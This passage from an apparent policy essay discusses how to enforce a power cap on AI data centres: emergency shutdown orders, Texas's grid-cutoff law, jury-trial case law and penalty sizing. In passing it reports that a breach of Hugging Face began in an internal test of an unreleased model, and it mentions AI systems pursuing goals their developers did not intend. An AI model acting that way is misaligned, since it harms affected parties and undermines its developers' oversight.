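An administrative order would be faster, and the kill switch bill has a usable procedure for one. A company that received an emergency order would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have to obey the order in the meantime, but could challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It would also have to preserve its records, warn its users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit, telemetry or inspection.

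For a compute cap, it makes sense for the regulator to act first and hold the hearing afterwards, because a developer could otherwise finish its training run before the hearing ended. Idling 10 MW costs the owner about $270,000 a day, so if the regulator misread the meter and took the full seven days to correct the mistake, the owner would lose about $1.9 million. Congress could require the regulator to repay that loss.

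The kill switch bill, H.R. 9917, would be a poor substitute for a cap, because a shutdown order would depend on an incident involving the AI system, not on how much computing power it uses. The bill also covers only systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so a model trained only for a company's own use would be exempt. OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face helped prompt the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill is still in committee, though Lieu, a California Democrat, wants it passed before this Congress ends.

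Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that such a power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. The worry is reasonable when officials have to judge whether an AI system has pursued a goal that its developer didn't intend. They would have much less room for abuse if they could act only on a certified meter reading and cut only the megawatts above the limit.

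### Texas's law, and the other tenants

Texas already requires some data centres to accept forced power cuts. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers electricity customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect to the high-voltage grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut their power during shortages severe enough to require blackouts. The grid operator, ERCOT, can also tell large sites with enough backup generation to use it or reduce their load when an emergency is near. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and gas facilities.

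Texas's Senate Bill 6 is meant to prevent blackouts, so it lets the state cut power to a data centre that has done nothing wrong but doesn't let it punish one for using too much electricity over a year. The bill is a useful precedent for timing, because the cutoff switch has to be in place before the site connects, when the developer still needs a connection from the utility and has a strong reason to cooperate.

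A federal cap would need more switches than Texas requires. Cutting only the grid connection at the 100 MW site would remove 60 MW, but the turbines would still supply 40 MW to whichever computers the operator chose. An order should therefore cover the generators and batteries as well. The operator should reduce the load in steps, because suddenly losing a large site can destabilise the grid.

Disconnecting the whole building would often be excessive, because a colocation site may hold a hospital's patient records or an emergency call system beside a developer's accelerators. A regulator could instead apply increasingly severe measures:

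- The operator lowers the power limit on the accelerators, which it can usually do in software. A site that draws 110 MW against a limit of 100 MW has to cut its IT load by about 9%.
- If that fails, the operator or an inspector opens the breakers on the halls that have exceeded their share.
- The utility cuts off the whole site only if the operator refuses both or has bypassed the breakers.

For this to work, the operator would have to put critical tenants on separate circuits and register them in advance. Hospitals should also keep a backup elsewhere, because any data centre can fail. The kill switch bill makes some allowance for such users by requiring officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to have companies move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI.

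Registration would also prevent a developer from exempting a whole building by hosting a hospital's records in it. If the records needed 50 kW, the exemption would cover only 50 kW, and the other halls would not be exempt.

### Warnings, hearings and juries

A company should usually get notice and a chance to fix a mistake before it pays a penalty, but a grace period can become a loophole. The kill switch bill would forgive trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would give companies seven days to comply before the government enforced its minimum fine of $100,000 a day, according to King & Spalding. Either period is more than long enough to fix a typing error in a report. But if a 30-day grace period applied to the cap itself, a site could run 10 MW over, earn about $8 million, correct the problem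 on the last day and start again. The operator should therefore owe the charge from the first excess megawatt-hour, and correcting the problem within the grace period should only spare it extra penalties.

The Seventh Amendment, which protects the right to a jury in many civil cases, limits how the agency can collect penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud through in-house hearings. The Court qualified that holding on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*, ruling 8–1 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may still issue penalty orders without a jury. The Court treated the orders as mere statements of the FCC's views, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026).

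The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes the FCC's procedure. The FCC notifies a company of the alleged violation, considers its reply and issues an order. The company can pay and then appeal to a court that has no jury and largely accepts the FCC's account of the facts. Or it can do nothing, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue. If it does, a jury considers the case afresh and need not defer to the FCC's findings.

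Congress could copy this for a cap, but the orders passed the Court's test because they have so little force. The FCC can't charge interest on an unpaid penalty or hold it against the company in other proceedings. A cap regulator under the same rules probably couldn't withhold next year's allowances from a company for not paying a disputed fine. At a 5% annual return, paying a $219 million fine five years late without interest would be equivalent to paying only about $172 million on time. The phone companies' case took even longer. Reports of the abuses appeared in 2018, the FCC ordered fines of $12 million to $80 million in 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled two years later.

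This procedure also gives the Justice Department a veto, because it can decline to sue. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let agencies bring their own cases. That would remove the veto, but a president who can dismiss the agency's head could still stop the case.

A fine for exceeding a megawatt limit might not need a jury. In *Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without one, because Congress had created a duty unknown to the common law. A limit on electricity use looks similar. But the *Jarkesy* majority was wary of that exception, and false reporting resembles fraud, which was the issue in *Jarkesy*. Relying on *Atlas Roofing* would therefore be a considerable risk. The kill switch bill runs that risk, since it would let the department assess fines after its own hearing and doesn't mention a jury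 trial.

Orders to switch equipment off are less likely than fines to require a jury. The right to a jury covers the kinds of cases that courts of law heard historically, and injunctions came from courts of equity, which normally had no juries. Taking back allowances may also be safe, because it restores the cap and is arguably not a punishment. The regulator could therefore stop the breach and recover the lost megawatt-hours while the dispute over fines continued.

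A formula for the penalty would shorten that argument. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government sought fines from a developer who had filled in wetlands without a permit. The Court held that a jury had to decide whether he was liable but not how much he should pay, and noted that Congress may fix civil penalties itself. Under a charge of $2,500 per MWh, the jury would decide how many megawatt-hours the site had used above its limit, and a judge would multiply. The company could still dispute the meter reading, but its good intentions and clean record would no longer affect the basic charge, so it might well decide that a trial wasn't worth the expense.

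### Would anyone impose the largest penalties?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the harshest penalties of any current AI bill. Its maximum prison term is 20 years, which the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes as forced dissolution, with the company's charter cancelled and its business permanently ended. They could also forfeit assets and intellectual property connected to a violation, according to Tom's Guide.

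These penalties would deter companies if they expected prosecutors to use them. Prosecutors have been reluctant to destroy large companies since 2002, when the government charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing an investigation. The firm, which had about 28,000 American employees, collapsed after its conviction, and the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to serious failures to prevent money laundering and paid $1.9 billion, but the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute it as long as it reformed. British officials had warned that criminal charges could harm the financial system.

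A leading AI company would have a similar defence, because hospitals, banks and government agencies may depend on its models. Dissolving it would also do little to enforce the cap, because a rival would probably buy its accelerators.

Very large fines could also be challenged under the constitutional ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government sought to keep all of it. The Supreme Court held that taking the full amount would violate the ban, because the money was lawful and his only crime was failing to report it. The Court has not settled whether the ban protects companies, and a billion-dollar fine for a late power report could prompt a company to raise that question in court.

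But the objection doesn't justify small penalties, because a company would treat a fine below its gain as an extra electricity cost, however reliably the agency collected it. Congress should keep the routine penalty moderate and automatic, and reserve severe penalties for conduct that few people would excuse. It could multiply the charge by five if a company had hidden the breach. A company that secretly exceeded the cap by 10 MW for a year would then owe about $1.1 billion, enough to deter one that thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying. The $20 million daily fine would suit a company that refused to obey a shutdown order, since every day of refusal would be deliberate.

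Prison is also more credible in cases of concealment. In 2017 an American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, to seven years for his part in the company's emissions cheating. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but a manager has to serve a prison sentence personally. But few prosecutors would seek 20 years for an engineer who let a site run 3 MW over its limit during a heatwave, and the law shouldn't depend on their willingness to do so.

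Suspending a company's charter could be a useful penalty short of dissolution. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that, once the superintelligence bill's pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. A three-month suspension would cost a large developer far more than most fines, and its staff and customers could expect it to reopen. A cap regulator could do much the same by suspending a company's right to buy new allowances.

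Evidence from pollution control suggests that imposing penalties regularly does much to deter violations. In 2005, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine against an American pulp or paper mill cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came from other mills, which had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Data centre operators might respond the same way, although the mills' fines were small and operators could gain a lot from extra computing. If a regulator billed every overrun in its first year, including those with a $2,500 penalty, operators would have some reason to believe that it would also collect the $219 million penalty.
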